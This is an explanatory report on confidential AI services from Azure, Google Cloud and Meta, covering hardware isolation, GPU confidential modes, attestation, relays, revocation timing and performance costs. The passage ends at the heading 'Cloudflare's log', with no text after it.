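# Confidential AI Services from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Meta

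## What do confidential AI services promise, and what does the promise rest on?

Confidential AI services run an AI model on a remote server without letting the company that operates the server read the model's inputs or outputs. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent such servers to business customers. Meta runs its own service, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp such as summaries of unread messages. These services rely on a few hardware features from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, and on a procedure that lets a remote machine prove what software it is running.

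### Data in use

Ordinary encryption protects data while it travels over a network and while it sits on a disk. It does not protect data during computation, because a language model needs the prompt unencrypted to process it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list what is exposed in an ordinary server's memory while a model answers: the prompt, the generated text, the model's cached intermediate results, and its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Any software or person with enough privilege can read all of it, including the host operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines) and a technician at the rack.

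Even if a provider sincerely promises not to look at a user's data, a rogue employee or an intruder still can, and the user has no way of noticing. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* describes the alternative as "technical and verifiable control" by data owners. This requires a barrier that stops the operator from seeing the data, and a way for the user to check that the barrier is in place before sending anything.

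The barrier protects different things for different parties. Users care most about their prompts and outputs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of health records that an insurer processes with a model in the cloud. Developers care about the weights, because they may have spent tens of millions of dollars on training and someone could steal the result by copying it once. Training data is at risk when a customer adapts a model on rented machines. It can also leak later if someone trains a model on stolen records and others extract names and medical histories from it. Protecting one party does not always protect another. A company that rents a confidential machine to run a chatbot keeps its weights from the cloud provider, but the chatbot's users may still have to trust the company.

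Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing directly on encrypted data, would remove the need to trust the hardware. Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times, with simple image recognition taking minutes, which rules it out for large models. The industry chose confidential hardware because it slows computation far less. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% for well-configured confidential hardware and 30 to 40% for stock software.

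### The confidential virtual machine

Confidential AI services rely on the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the machine's owner and other software on the machine. Cloud services mostly use a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects memory. A separate security processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and passes it to the memory controllers, which encrypt data written to main memory and decrypt it when reading it back. The hypervisor never has access to the key. The encryption also depends on each block's physical address, so an attacker cannot usefully move a block elsewhere. Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from restoring an old page of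 memory or mapping two addresses to one page, so SEV-SNP adds a table of page ownership that the processor checks when it translates addresses.

Intel's TDX similarly places the virtual machine in an encrypted, integrity-protected region of memory. Both designs run ordinary Linux and AI software without changes. In exchange, the customer must trust the entire guest operating system and its services, as Chrapek and colleagues point out for TDX by comparing it with SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs. The operating system and services become part of the trusted computing base, which is the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold.

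### Adding a GPU

Large models run on GPUs, but by default a GPU, like a network card, cannot access a CVM's memory. NVIDIA's H100, part of its Hopper generation, was the first GPU with a full confidential mode. In that mode, the GPU blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory and hides most of its control registers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested how well the registers were hidden by reading an H100's whole register window in four-byte steps. The share of fields returning non-zero values fell from 7.94% without confidential mode to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, with it. NVIDIA has not documented what all of those fields do.

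The GPU proves its identity with a private key that NVIDIA burns into fuses during manufacture. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA destroys every other copy. At start-up the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it records a cryptographic hash, called a measurement, of what it loaded. NVIDIA's driver inside the CVM then agrees on a secret session key with the GPU.

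From then on, data crosses PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, through a "bounce buffer", which is memory that the host can read. The CVM encrypts the data before placing it in the buffer. The GPU copies it into protected memory, decrypts it and runs the computation. The GPU then encrypts the result and returns it by the same route. Each message carries an authentication tag that reveals tampering, and both ends count messages, so an old message sent again fails to decrypt.

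Gu and colleagues found this protection incomplete on several paths between the CVM and the GPU. The driver's commands to the GPU's control processor are encrypted, but most of the surrounding metadata is not. A hostile host could follow the sequence of calls, and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Some of the signals that coordinate moving memory pages between processor and GPU, and wiping freed GPU memory, are also unprotected. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

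The H100 has two larger gaps. First, it does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor in the same package. Access rules keep other software out, but the data is in plaintext. Second, it does not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so traffic is exposed in the Hopper mode for large models, which assigns eight GPUs to one CVM. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attacker could read that traffic, and described the choice as a deliberate trade of security for speed. It added that the attacker would need a hard-to-find analyser for a proprietary protocol and would probably have to modify the circuit board. A model small enough to run on a single GPU avoids the NVLink problem.

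Blackwell, the next generation, closes only the second gap. Its NVLink has encryption hardware, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a limit of eight GPUs for its HGX B200 and B300 systems. The software came later than the chips. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer first found NVLink missing from an eight-GPU confidential machine and later reported success with driver version 590. On the B300, a host can divide the GPUs among several confidential tenants. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the host still manages the switches that connect the GPUs.

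The sources disagree about whether data is encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it is. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs keep model weights as plaintext in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), protected by access controls, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of confidential AI hosting, also says that HBM is not encrypted. Their account is more convincing. It also fits the architecture that Gu and colleagues describe, in which data must be plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to work on it.

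### How a machine proves what it runs

These protections only help users who can tell a protected machine from an ordinary one. Attestation lets them do this. The hardware signs a statement of its measurements, and a remote party checks the statement before sending data or keys. The details differ among vendors, but a typical exchange with an AMD processor works as follows.

1. The CVM boots. The security processor hashes the firmware, the operating system kernel and the start-up settings. A change of one byte would produce a different measurement.
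2. The client, for instance a phone, sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. Software inside the CVM generates a fresh key pair for the session. The private half stays inside.
4. The CVM passes the nonce and a hash of the public key to the security processor. The processor adds them to a report beside the measurement and the firmware versions, and signs the report with a key unique to that chip.
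5. The client checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key through an AMD signing key to AMD's root key, which the client already holds. It also checks that AMD has not revoked a certificate along the way.
6. The client looks for its own nonce in the report, which rules out an old recording. It then compares the public key in the report with the one securing the connection, which rules out an impostor who forwards a genuine report from another machine.
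7. The client compares the measurement with a list of expected values and rejects outdated firmware.
8. The client sends its data. Alternatively, a key server hands over the key to an encrypted model or dataset, a step known as key release.

The firmware check in step 7 matters because outdated firmware can leave known flaws unfixed. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen publications on flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, many of which require firmware or microcode updates. AMD derives the chip's signing key partly from the firmware versions, so a machine with old firmware cannot sign as if it had the new version.

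Intel's procedure differs mainly at step 4. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the CVM sends its report to a separate signing enclave on the same host, which signs it with a key certified by Intel. The GPU also needs its own attestation. The verifier, the program that checks the evidence, may run inside the CVM or as a remote service, such as the one NVIDIA operates. The verifier compares up to 64 measurements from the GPU with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware and supplies the reference values, and no step in the procedure lets an outsider check NVIDIA itself.

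### Genuine hardware, dishonest code

Suppose an operator offers a service that summarises messages. Program A reads the messages, returns a summary and deletes the messages. Program B does the same but also sends a copy of every message to another server. A's measurement begins with 4f1c and B's with 9e07. If the operator boots B, the chip signs 9e07, and the signature is valid. The certificates lead to AMD, the nonce is fresh and the connection is encrypted, but it ends in a program that sends every message to another server.

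Only the comparison in step 7 could catch this, and only if the client knows that 9e07 is a bad value. An operator that also writes the client app can add 9e07 to the list of accepted values. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines a trusted computer as one that guarantees a program does what it is told if the program is "correctly constructed".

Trustworthy application code may not be enough either. Schambach and colleagues describe CVMs under Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud software. An administrator can use a routine command to open a session with full rights inside the CVM, even when hardware attestation works correctly. Their remedy is to measure the application separately, release keys only to it, and disable memory dumps in the guest system.

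A transparency log makes it harder for the operator to hide a program. The operator must enter the hash of every release in a record that nobody can quietly rewrite, preferably one that a third party keeps, and clients refuse any measurement without proof of an entry. The operator can still run B, but only if 9e07 appears where researchers can see it and ask for the corresponding software. It also cannot serve B to one person and A to everyone else without leaving a trace. An entry does not show that the code is safe. The log's value depends on whether researchers can obtain the software and do examine it, and on whether every reader sees the same entries.

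### Hiding the sender

Even when a request's content is protected, the request reveals the network address it came from. An operator who knows the sender could route that person's requests to a machine it has tampered with. Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) keeps the address separate from the content by sending requests through a relay run by another company. The relay can see the user's address but can't decrypt the request. The service's gateway can decrypt the OHTTP layer, but it sees only the relay's address.

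That layer uses hybrid public key encryption (HPKE). The user's device uses the gateway's public key to derive a new symmetric key for each request, then encrypts the request with that symmetric key. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the request. The design has two weaknesses. The relay and the operator could pool what they know, and a user given a specially made public key could be distinguished from other users. Meta therefore has devices fetch the keys from a third party. The aim is non-targetability, meaning that an attacker cannot target a particular user without attacking the whole system.

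### What the chip makers exclude

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks, replayed data and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that NVIDIA's design should withstand. Basic physical attacks include the use of interposers, devices inserted into a connection such as PCIe or the memory bus to record the traffic. The paper excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks.

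The first exclusion is hard to avoid, since whoever runs a server can unplug it. The user then loses the service, but their data stays confidential because the encryption keys are lost when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

Side channels, which are leaks through timing, memory use or other by-products of computation, are a more serious problem. Meta reports that AMD excludes several kinds from SEV-SNP's guarantees, most prominently Prime and Probe. An attacking program fills the processor's cache with its own data, waits while the victim program runs, and then times its own accesses to learn which data the victim displaced. The pattern can reveal what the victim was computing. Software authors have to guard against this themselves, which they can do by writing code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets. NVIDIA switches off performance counters and debugging ports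 in confidential mode, but Gu and colleagues found that the timing of some transfers could still reveal their size.

Gu and colleagues list opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring or the HBM among the excluded physical attacks. This is difficult and will probably destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues still consider it a risk to model weights, which stay in the same memory for as long as the service runs, and propose scattering them so that a raw copy is harder to reassemble. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of a TEE. According to Meta, the definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, requires that unauthorised parties cannot view data in use. Meta counts anyone with physical access to the hardware among those parties, and in a cloud data centre the operator has the most physical access.

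## How do Azure and Google Cloud run AI inside protected machines?

Azure and Google Cloud sell confidential AI mainly as rented machines. The customer gets a confidential virtual machine (CVM) with a GPU, installs a model on it and decides who may send it prompts. In a protected model service, the provider runs both the model and the machine, and the customer only sends requests. Azure's chief technology officer, Russinovich (2024), writes in *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* that most developers prefer to call a service because it is convenient and cheap to scale. They have to use a service for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series, because they don't have the weights to install.

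A company that rents a machine chooses the software itself, so it only has to confirm that the cloud started that software on genuine hardware. Someone who calls a service also has to find out what the provider's software does with the prompt.

### Azure's confidential GPU machines

Azure has one family of confidential GPU machines, the NCC H100 v5. Each machine pairs an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and a single H100 GPU. Microsoft's *General Availability* notice lists 40 processor cores and 320 GB of system memory for the version Microsoft tested. Customers cannot resize the machine, and Ubuntu 22.04 is the only operating system Microsoft lists as qualified for it.

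The machine proves its state in two phases, first for the processor side and then for the GPU. In the first phase, AMD's security processor hashes a layer of Microsoft firmware, the Hardware Compatibility Layer, which starts before the customer's operating system. That layer contains a virtual TPM, which records the rest of the start-up. A TPM (trusted platform module) is normally a small security chip that keeps a running record of what a computer loads. Software can change one of its registers only by this rule:

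new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Loading the same components in the same order always produces the same final value in a register, and no one can set that value directly. Azure's virtual TPM keeps these registers in software for the kernel and the initial file system.

A verifier therefore needs two reports. The one signed by the AMD chip shows that the expected firmware layer started, and the one from the virtual TPM shows what that layer then loaded. The second report is reliable only if the firmware layer is trustworthy, because a malicious layer could record a start-up that never happened. Microsoft wrote the layer, so a customer who wants to keep data from Microsoft still depends on Microsoft's code. Microsoft has released its software for this layer, OpenHCL, as open source, so outsiders can at least read it.

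The second phase begins when the GPU driver loads. The GPU sends a report on its firmware, microcode and configuration, signed with a key it creates each time it starts. A verifier program inside the CVM checks the report and then enables the GPU. AMD's chip signs nothing about the GPU, so the only link between the two phases is that the first phase measured the verifier.

### One request through Azure's confidential inferencing

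Microsoft's protected model service is called confidential inferencing. It runs on the same GPU machines. An ordinary encrypted web connection would not be enough for it, because in a large service that connection ends at a load balancer, which has to read requests in order to distribute them. Microsoft's design therefore encrypts the prompt separately. Russinovich's post describes the route of a request:

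1. The client asks Azure's key management service for its current HPKE public key. The service returns the key with hardware evidence that it generated the key securely, and with a receipt from a transparency ledger. The receipt ties the key to a key release policy, which lists the properties a machine must have to receive the matching private key.
2. The client checks this evidence, encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it as an OHTTP message. It may use a relay outside Azure to hide its network address.
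3. Azure's front-end servers authenticate the request, count it for billing and pass it to a free GPU machine. They see only ciphertext.
4. A gateway program inside the CVM receives the message. If it does not yet hold the private key, it sends its attestation evidence to Microsoft Azure Attestation, a verifier that Microsoft runs, and gets back a signed token.
5. The gateway presents the token to the key service, along with ledger receipts showing that Microsoft registered the machine's disk image and container policy. The key service compares the token with the key release policy. If they match, it sends the private key, encrypted so that only this CVM can open it.
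6. The gateway decrypts the prompt and hands it to the model. It encrypts the answer for the client, and the service discards the prompt.

The virtual TPM's registers depend on both the disk image and the container policy, so a change to either one blocks step 5. The image builder hashes every block of the disk's main partition and combines the hashes into a tree with a single root hash. The virtual TPM records this root hash, and the system checks each block against the tree whenever it reads one.

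The container policy deals with the Kubernetes problem that Schambach and colleagues described, in which an administrator opens a session inside a correctly attested CVM. The policy lists which containers may run and with what commands, settings and privileges. A program inside the CVM rejects any Kubernetes instruction that the policy doesn't allow.

The ledger protects users less than a requirement for prior approval would. Microsoft can change the code or the key release policy at any time if it registers the change first, because an urgent security fix cannot wait for every user's consent. Auditors may therefore find a bad version in the record only after it has handled prompts. They also cannot read the proprietary inference code that some OpenAI models use. For these models, Russinovich proposes relying on limits around the program, such as restricted network and disk access, to show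 that it does not leak data. Some information leaves the protected machine by design, including the length of each answer, which the billing system needs.

A caller also cannot choose which service checks the GPU machine. The key service accepts tokens from Microsoft Azure Attestation, so if Azure Attestation issued a false token, the key service could release the private key to the wrong machine.

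More than two years after Microsoft announced confidential inferencing, the only model announced for it is Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, and it does not cover a chat model. Microsoft's current product list also mentions only Whisper. The slides of Russinovich's *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, from a June 2026 conference, still list confidential inferencing as a preview and the GPU machines as generally available.

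### OpenAI's own pilot

OpenAI has since begun testing its own protected service, Private Inference. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*. Prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested hardware that OpenAI's staff should be unable to see inside. OpenAI calls the product an alpha version and has not set a general release date. Faisal does not say whose hardware it uses, who verifies the attestation or whether OpenAI will log its software publicly. How much a customer can check depends on these details.

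Private Safety Processing works alongside Private Inference to search for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that it looks for patterns across a customer's related requests, since someone may spread a harmful project over many harmless-looking prompts. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. When the automated system flags something, OpenAI's staff see the alert's category and severity but not the text. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material are an exception, and OpenAI keeps them for manual review. A customer who wants assurance about privacy would have to examine this monitoring software as well as the model server, because it is designed to send out information about private content.

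### Google's confidential machines

Google Cloud's first confidential GPU machine, the a3-highgpu-1g, also has a single H100, but pairs it with an Intel processor and TDX. At the general release, *From clicks to clusters* listed three data-centre zones for it, one in Europe and two in the United States.

The Intel design records the start-up differently from Azure's. Intel's TDX module, part of the processor's trusted software, stores the measurement of the first firmware in one register and those of the kernel and later components in others. The customer can therefore learn what the machine loaded without a virtual TPM written by the cloud company. But the first firmware is Google's, and Google has not published its source code.

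In June 2026 Google added a preview of confidential G4 machines, which use NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and are available in every region that has ordinary G4 machines. Lugani and Narjala (2026) write in the announcement, *Verifiable, private AI*, that the processors use AMD SEV, the name of the older technology that SEV-SNP extends. The difference matters for attestation because Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes reports signed by AMD's chip only for SEV-SNP, while plain SEV machines rely on a virtual TPM that Google manages. But the announcement also quotes a customer who chose G4 for its hardware-signed attestation, so Google may be using "SEV" to include SEV-SNP. A buyer should therefore check which version a machine has.

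Google released open-source software at the same time that encrypts prompts all the way from a user's app to the model server. The app checks the server's attestation while setting up the connection and sends nothing if the check fails. This lets a company that rents a machine offer its users some of the protection Microsoft promises with Azure's confidential inferencing. The connection does not hide the user's network address. Hiding it would need a separate relay.

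### Confidential Space

A rented CVM protects a customer's data from the cloud company, but whoever administers the CVM can still read it. Google's Confidential Space blocks the administrator's access too. Google built it for organisations that want to compute on combined data without showing one another their data.

Suppose two hospitals want to train a model on both sets of patient records, and a software company will run the training. The company packages its program as a container, which each hospital reviews. Each hospital then encrypts its records and writes a policy that releases the decryption key only to a container that has the approved hash and is running on Google's Confidential Space system image. This image is a stripped-down, hardened version of Google's operating system for containers, and it prevents the operator from accessing the running workload.

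When the company starts the container, a verifier called Google Cloud Attestation compares the machine's evidence with approved values and Google's own security rules, then issues a signed token describing the machine and the workload (Kolga and Lo, 2025, *Innovate with Confidential Computing*). The container presents the token to each hospital's access system and receives the keys. If the company had altered one line of the program, the container's hash would have changed and the hospitals' systems would have withheld the keys.

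The token follows a common login standard, so a hospital can keep its data and keys with another cloud company, such as Amazon. The hospital can check the token's signature with a key fetched from Google or against a root certificate it has already downloaded. Checking against the certificate works offline and prevents Google from collecting the network addresses of those who check.

The hospitals still have to judge the program correctly before approving it, because Confidential Space would release records to an approved container even if the container copied them into its results. The service also needed GPUs for AI work, and Google made support for H100-generation GPUs generally available in June 2026 after a preview.

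Google also uses protected hardware for its own service, Private AI Compute, introduced in 2025. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open design for the same purpose, outsiders can hardly verify the service because its code is closed and Google provides no binary to inspect. Google has been more open in hosting Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service behind Apple's AI features. Lugani and Narjala write that the two companies developed an open-source host system for it, which runs with Intel TDX and Blackwell GPUs.

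### Who checks the machine?

Microsoft Azure Attestation and Google Cloud Attestation save customers the work of reading hardware reports, but the cloud company is then judging its own machines. A customer who relies only on the token these services issue never sees the chip maker's signature and must trust the cloud company's statement that the signature was present and valid.

Google's customers have two alternatives. One is Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, which has a free tier. Lugani and Narjala announced its general availability for Confidential Space in June 2026. Customers on TDX machines already have to trust Intel, so using the service does not add another company to trust. The other is to run the checks themselves, which for some may be the only alternative to Intel. According to Google's documentation, Google Cloud Attestation supports only AMD SEV on plain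 Confidential VMs, which would exclude the H100 machines. However, Kolga and Lo list TDX as supported, so Google's pages are inconsistent.

The security firm CENSUS tried both alternatives on early versions of Google's H100 machines. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) found that Intel's service worked, but that the client must still compare Intel's token with the original hardware report. Otherwise the client is trusting a web service instead of the hardware. CENSUS also found a bug in the service and reported it to Intel. It concluded that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each machine's reports and so could sign a false report that passes every check, though CENSUS considers this unlikely.

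The team compared the measurements with values it had computed from a known Ubuntu image. One of the start-up registers matched exactly. The team could not fully verify two other values. Google's tool could reproduce the measurement of its firmware, but without source code this shows only that the firmware is the one Google signed. Intel offered no way at the time to rebuild the TDX module and confirm its hash.

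Linking the CPU's evidence to the GPU's was harder. Intel's service has a combined check for both, but it did not work on Google Cloud, so CENSUS linked them manually. The client first checked the CPU report, which tied a server program in the CVM to the certificate for its encrypted connection. The program then checked that the GPU was in confidential mode, obtained a token from NVIDIA's verification service and passed it to the client. The link depends on this program, which itself generates the nonce for the GPU check, so the client relies on the CPU measurements to show that the program can be trusted.

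The GPU driver needs the same support from the CPU side. CENSUS points out that the GPU's report covers the firmware on the GPU but not the driver that loaded it. A malicious driver could interfere while setting up the encryption between the CVM and the GPU, and the GPU's report would still look normal. Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot, which lets the machine load only signed drivers. It also warns in its documentation that GPU attestation sometimes fails because of a mismatched measurement, in which case the customer must stop the machine completely and start it again. Customers used to such false alarms may be slower to react to a real alarm.

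### What confidential mode costs

In its release notice, Microsoft calls the slowdown negligible for most of the models it tested, but larger for small ones, where encrypting the traffic between CPU and GPU takes up more of the total time. An independent test on Google's H100 machine found a greater slowdown. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two language models with confidential mode off and on, first with requests arriving at a fixed rate.

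| Model | Requests sent per second | Tokens per second, standard | Tokens per second, confidential | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 1,459 | 1,239 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 | 994 | 820 | 17.5% |

The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential figure. It also reports that the average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. These increases are a poor guide to normal use because the waits were between about 280 and 504 seconds, which no chatbot user would accept. In a second test, which kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the standard machine completed only about 1.5 Mistral requests a second at full load. Sending 10 a second must therefore have created a long queue, which probably accounted for most of the measured wait.

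The second test is a better guide. Complete answers from Mistral took 12.3 to 15.6% longer in confidential mode, and those from Qwen took about 9% longer at most load levels. In confidential mode, Qwen stopped gaining speed at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 on the standard machine. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point. They tested with Secure Boot off, which is not the full configuration that Google recommends.

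These losses lie between those Asad and Grunseid measured for well-configured systems and those they measured for stock software. A service that changes models often will lose more than one that keeps a single model loaded, because each swap moves a full set of weights through the encrypted channel. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Martínez Ibarra and others, in which confidential GPUs took longer to swap models and had lower throughput.

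### Which models fit

Memory is a harder limit than speed. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each needs

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

for its weights alone. The H100 in Google's machine has 80 GB. Storing each parameter in 8 bits reduces the weights to 70 GB, which fits but leaves only 10 GB for everything else, including the cached intermediate results of every conversation in progress. At 4 bits the weights take 35 GB, usually with some loss of quality.

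Larger models need several GPUs, but the protected H100 machines on both clouds have only one each. The eight-GPU mode for the H100 generation would leave traffic between GPUs unencrypted. A provider can instead divide a model among several CVMs, and Microsoft designed its key service to supply keys for encrypting the traffic between them. But that traffic crosses a network, which is much slower than NVLink. Where a cloud offers it, Blackwell's encrypted NVLink lets GPUs exchange encrypted data without using the slower network.

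Training needs far more memory than inference. In a common set-up, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages kept by the training algorithm. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,120 GB for one with 70 billion. Even the smaller model doesn't fit on one H100 unless part of the data moves to ordinary memory, and every such move passes through the encrypted channel. Microsoft recommends its machines for training small and medium-sized models. A customer can also adapt a larger model by freezing its weights and training a small set of added ones, which avoids most of the 16 bytes per parameter. A machine with one GPU is far too small for confidential training of a frontier model from scratch.

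## How does Meta's Private Processing handle a WhatsApp request?

In Meta's Private Processing, the WhatsApp app checks the server before sending it any messages, because most WhatsApp users can't read an attestation report themselves. Azure's and Google's customers are mostly companies with engineers who can read one. Meta writes the app and the server software and runs the service on its own infrastructure, but it uses two outside companies, Fastly and Cloudflare, to limit what it can do alone.

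Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 as a way to summarise unread messages and suggest how to word new ones. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers cannot read them, but large language models often need more computing power than a phone has. The service launched later that year, according to a conference abstract by Hui (2026), who works on it at Meta. Meta has since added a private chatbot and is preparing a version for its AI glasses. The third version of Meta's white paper, dated 20 October 2026, describes the current design.

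### From the phone to a machine

Suppose Ana asks WhatsApp to summarise 40 unread messages from a family group. Her phone first needs an anonymous credential, a token that proves a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without identifying them. The phone gets the token from a Meta server and can use it a limited number of times. Meta can see Ana's phone collecting the token, but the cryptography disguises it before it is used, so Meta cannot recognise it later.

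Meta could get around this by signing Ana's token with a key it used for nobody else. The phone therefore checks the token against public keys it fetches from Fastly, a content delivery company. Fastly also supplies the public key for the OHTTP layer. Meta signs these keys and the app checks the signature, so Fastly cannot substitute its own. To give Ana a special key, Meta would have to sign it and Fastly would have to deliver it to her alone.

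The phone then starts a TLS session, the kind of encrypted connection that secures web traffic. It puts the session's opening message and the token into a request, encrypts the request with the OHTTP key and sends it to the relay, which Fastly also runs. Fastly sees only Ana's network address and the request's size and timing. It forwards the request to Meta's gateway without the address.

The gateway removes the OHTTP encryption, checks the token and picks a machine based on region, cluster and load. Meta knows which machine will serve the request but not which user sent it, so an insider cannot steer Ana's request to a particular machine.

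Fastly's two roles make its independence from Meta especially important. If the companies pooled their records, they could use timing to match an address at the relay with a request at the gateway. They still could not read Ana's messages, because the TLS session ends inside the protected machine.

Cloudflare signs hashes of Meta's software when Meta releases it. During a request, the machine passes those signatures to the phone, which already holds Cloudflare's public key and can check them without contacting Cloudflare, so Cloudflare does not learn that Ana made a request.

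### What the phone checks

The chosen machine is a CVM protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. It returns a certificate containing its public key for the session and its attestation evidence. The phone checks the evidence using AMD's root key, minimum firmware versions and other reference values that Meta builds into the app. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages.

| The phone checks that | This stops |
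|---|---|
| AMD's root key vouches for the chip, through certificates that AMD has not revoked | An ordinary server posing as a protected one |
| The firmware meets a minimum version | A genuine chip with flaws that AMD has since fixed |
| The machine's settings match the app's policy | A genuine chip in an unsafe mode, such as one that allows debugging |
| The report contains the phone's nonce | An old attestation, replayed with a stolen session key |
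| The report contains a hash of the session's public key | An impostor forwarding another machine's report |
| Cloudflare has signed the hash of each required component, and the signature has not expired | Secret software, or an old version brought back |
| A current revocation list names none of the components | Software that Meta has withdrawn |

The start-up measurement covers a small initial file system, which contains the hash of the main file system. The main file system contains a loader that checks each application before running it. Trail of Bits reported in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that the measurement omitted the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system until Meta fixed this.

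Each kind of component has its own category in the log, so software written for one role cannot fill another. Meta also logs the identities of the AMD chips it uses, which should make it harder for an attacker to pass off a processor from elsewhere as one of Meta's.

At startup, the CVM, not the phone, checks the GPU. It compares the GPU's evidence with NVIDIA's reference values and the firmware versions that Meta uses, and shuts down if they do not match. As on Azure, the user relies on the CPU's measurements to show that the right program is checking the GPU. The user also relies on the app to do its own checks, and Meta can change the app in an update.

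### From the machine to the summary

Once the checks pass, the phone sends the 40 messages. The first machine runs the orchestrator, a program that coordinates the models. The orchestrator passes the text to other CVMs, which run the language model on H100 GPUs.

The phone has no direct connection to these model machines, so the orchestrator checks their attestation. To help set the standard for this check, the phone includes in its request the current time, its minimum firmware versions and the log-signing keys it trusts. If the phone's time or firmware minimums differ from the orchestrator's, the orchestrator uses the later time and the higher minimums. An orchestrator with outdated rules therefore cannot accept a model machine whose firmware the phone would reject.

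The machines keep no messages after the request. The orchestrator has no database, and the model machines discard their cached intermediate results. If a user asks a chatbot a follow-up question, the phone must resend the earlier conversation. The encrypted answer returns through the relay or through WhatsApp's chat servers, and Meta cannot read it either way.

Some models classify what users send. If flagged requests produced unusual traffic, Meta could learn something about their content without decrypting them. Meta says it designed the system to hide such clues, including the size of traffic between the orchestrator and the classifiers. OpenAI's pilot service, by contrast, deliberately shows staff the category and severity of an alert.

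Meta's engineers cannot log in to a running machine. They receive error messages that match an approved list, along with figures such as total processor and memory use. The list is part of the measured software, so Meta cannot loosen it without a new log entry. The machine does not filter the applications' numerical counters before sending them out, so their safety depends on Meta's own review of what each one counts.

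### When traffic bypasses the relay

For some features, the phone uses the relay only while Meta's gateway is choosing a machine. Later traffic goes directly over Meta's network, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta. The content stays encrypted, but Meta may be able to tell which address is using which machine.

Meta relies on random selection, a minimum number of machines to choose from and strict limits on retries to prevent targeting in these cases. Without the retry limits, an attacker could keep breaking the connection until the phone reached a compromised machine. If one machine in 1,000 were compromised and the phone chose at random up to three times, the chance of reaching it would be about 0.3%. Meta does not publish the actual limits or say which features use the direct route.

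### How long withdrawn software stays usable

Meta releases a new base system every week, and each version stays valid for weeks before expiring. Models can stay valid for months. To withdraw a faulty version sooner, Meta adds it to the revocation list, which the machine sends to the phone with its attestation. Meta publishes a new list every 3 hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list lasts 24 hours.

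Suppose Meta publishes a list at 12:00 and discovers a serious flaw in an image at 12:10. The 15:00 list includes that image, and phones that receive this list reject the image. But each machine gets its lists from its host, and an attacker who controls the host can withhold the 15:00 list and keep supplying the 12:00 list, whose signature is valid until 12:00 the next day. Phones could therefore accept the faulty image for 21 hours after its revocation, or 23 hours and 50 minutes after Meta found the flaw.

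If lists are issued every three hours, an attacker could keep using an image for 21 to 24 hours after Meta decides to revoke it. Signatures that expire faster would shorten this period, but an interruption at Cloudflare could then stop the whole service sooner. Setting the host's clock back would not extend the period, because the phone supplies its own time. The CVM also uses a protected AMD counter, which it sets at start-up from an authenticated time service.

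The white paper is inconsistent about how often machines receive the lists. According to another passage, the lists refresh daily. If so, a machine could have an outdated list for most of a day even without an attack.

### Cloudflare's log

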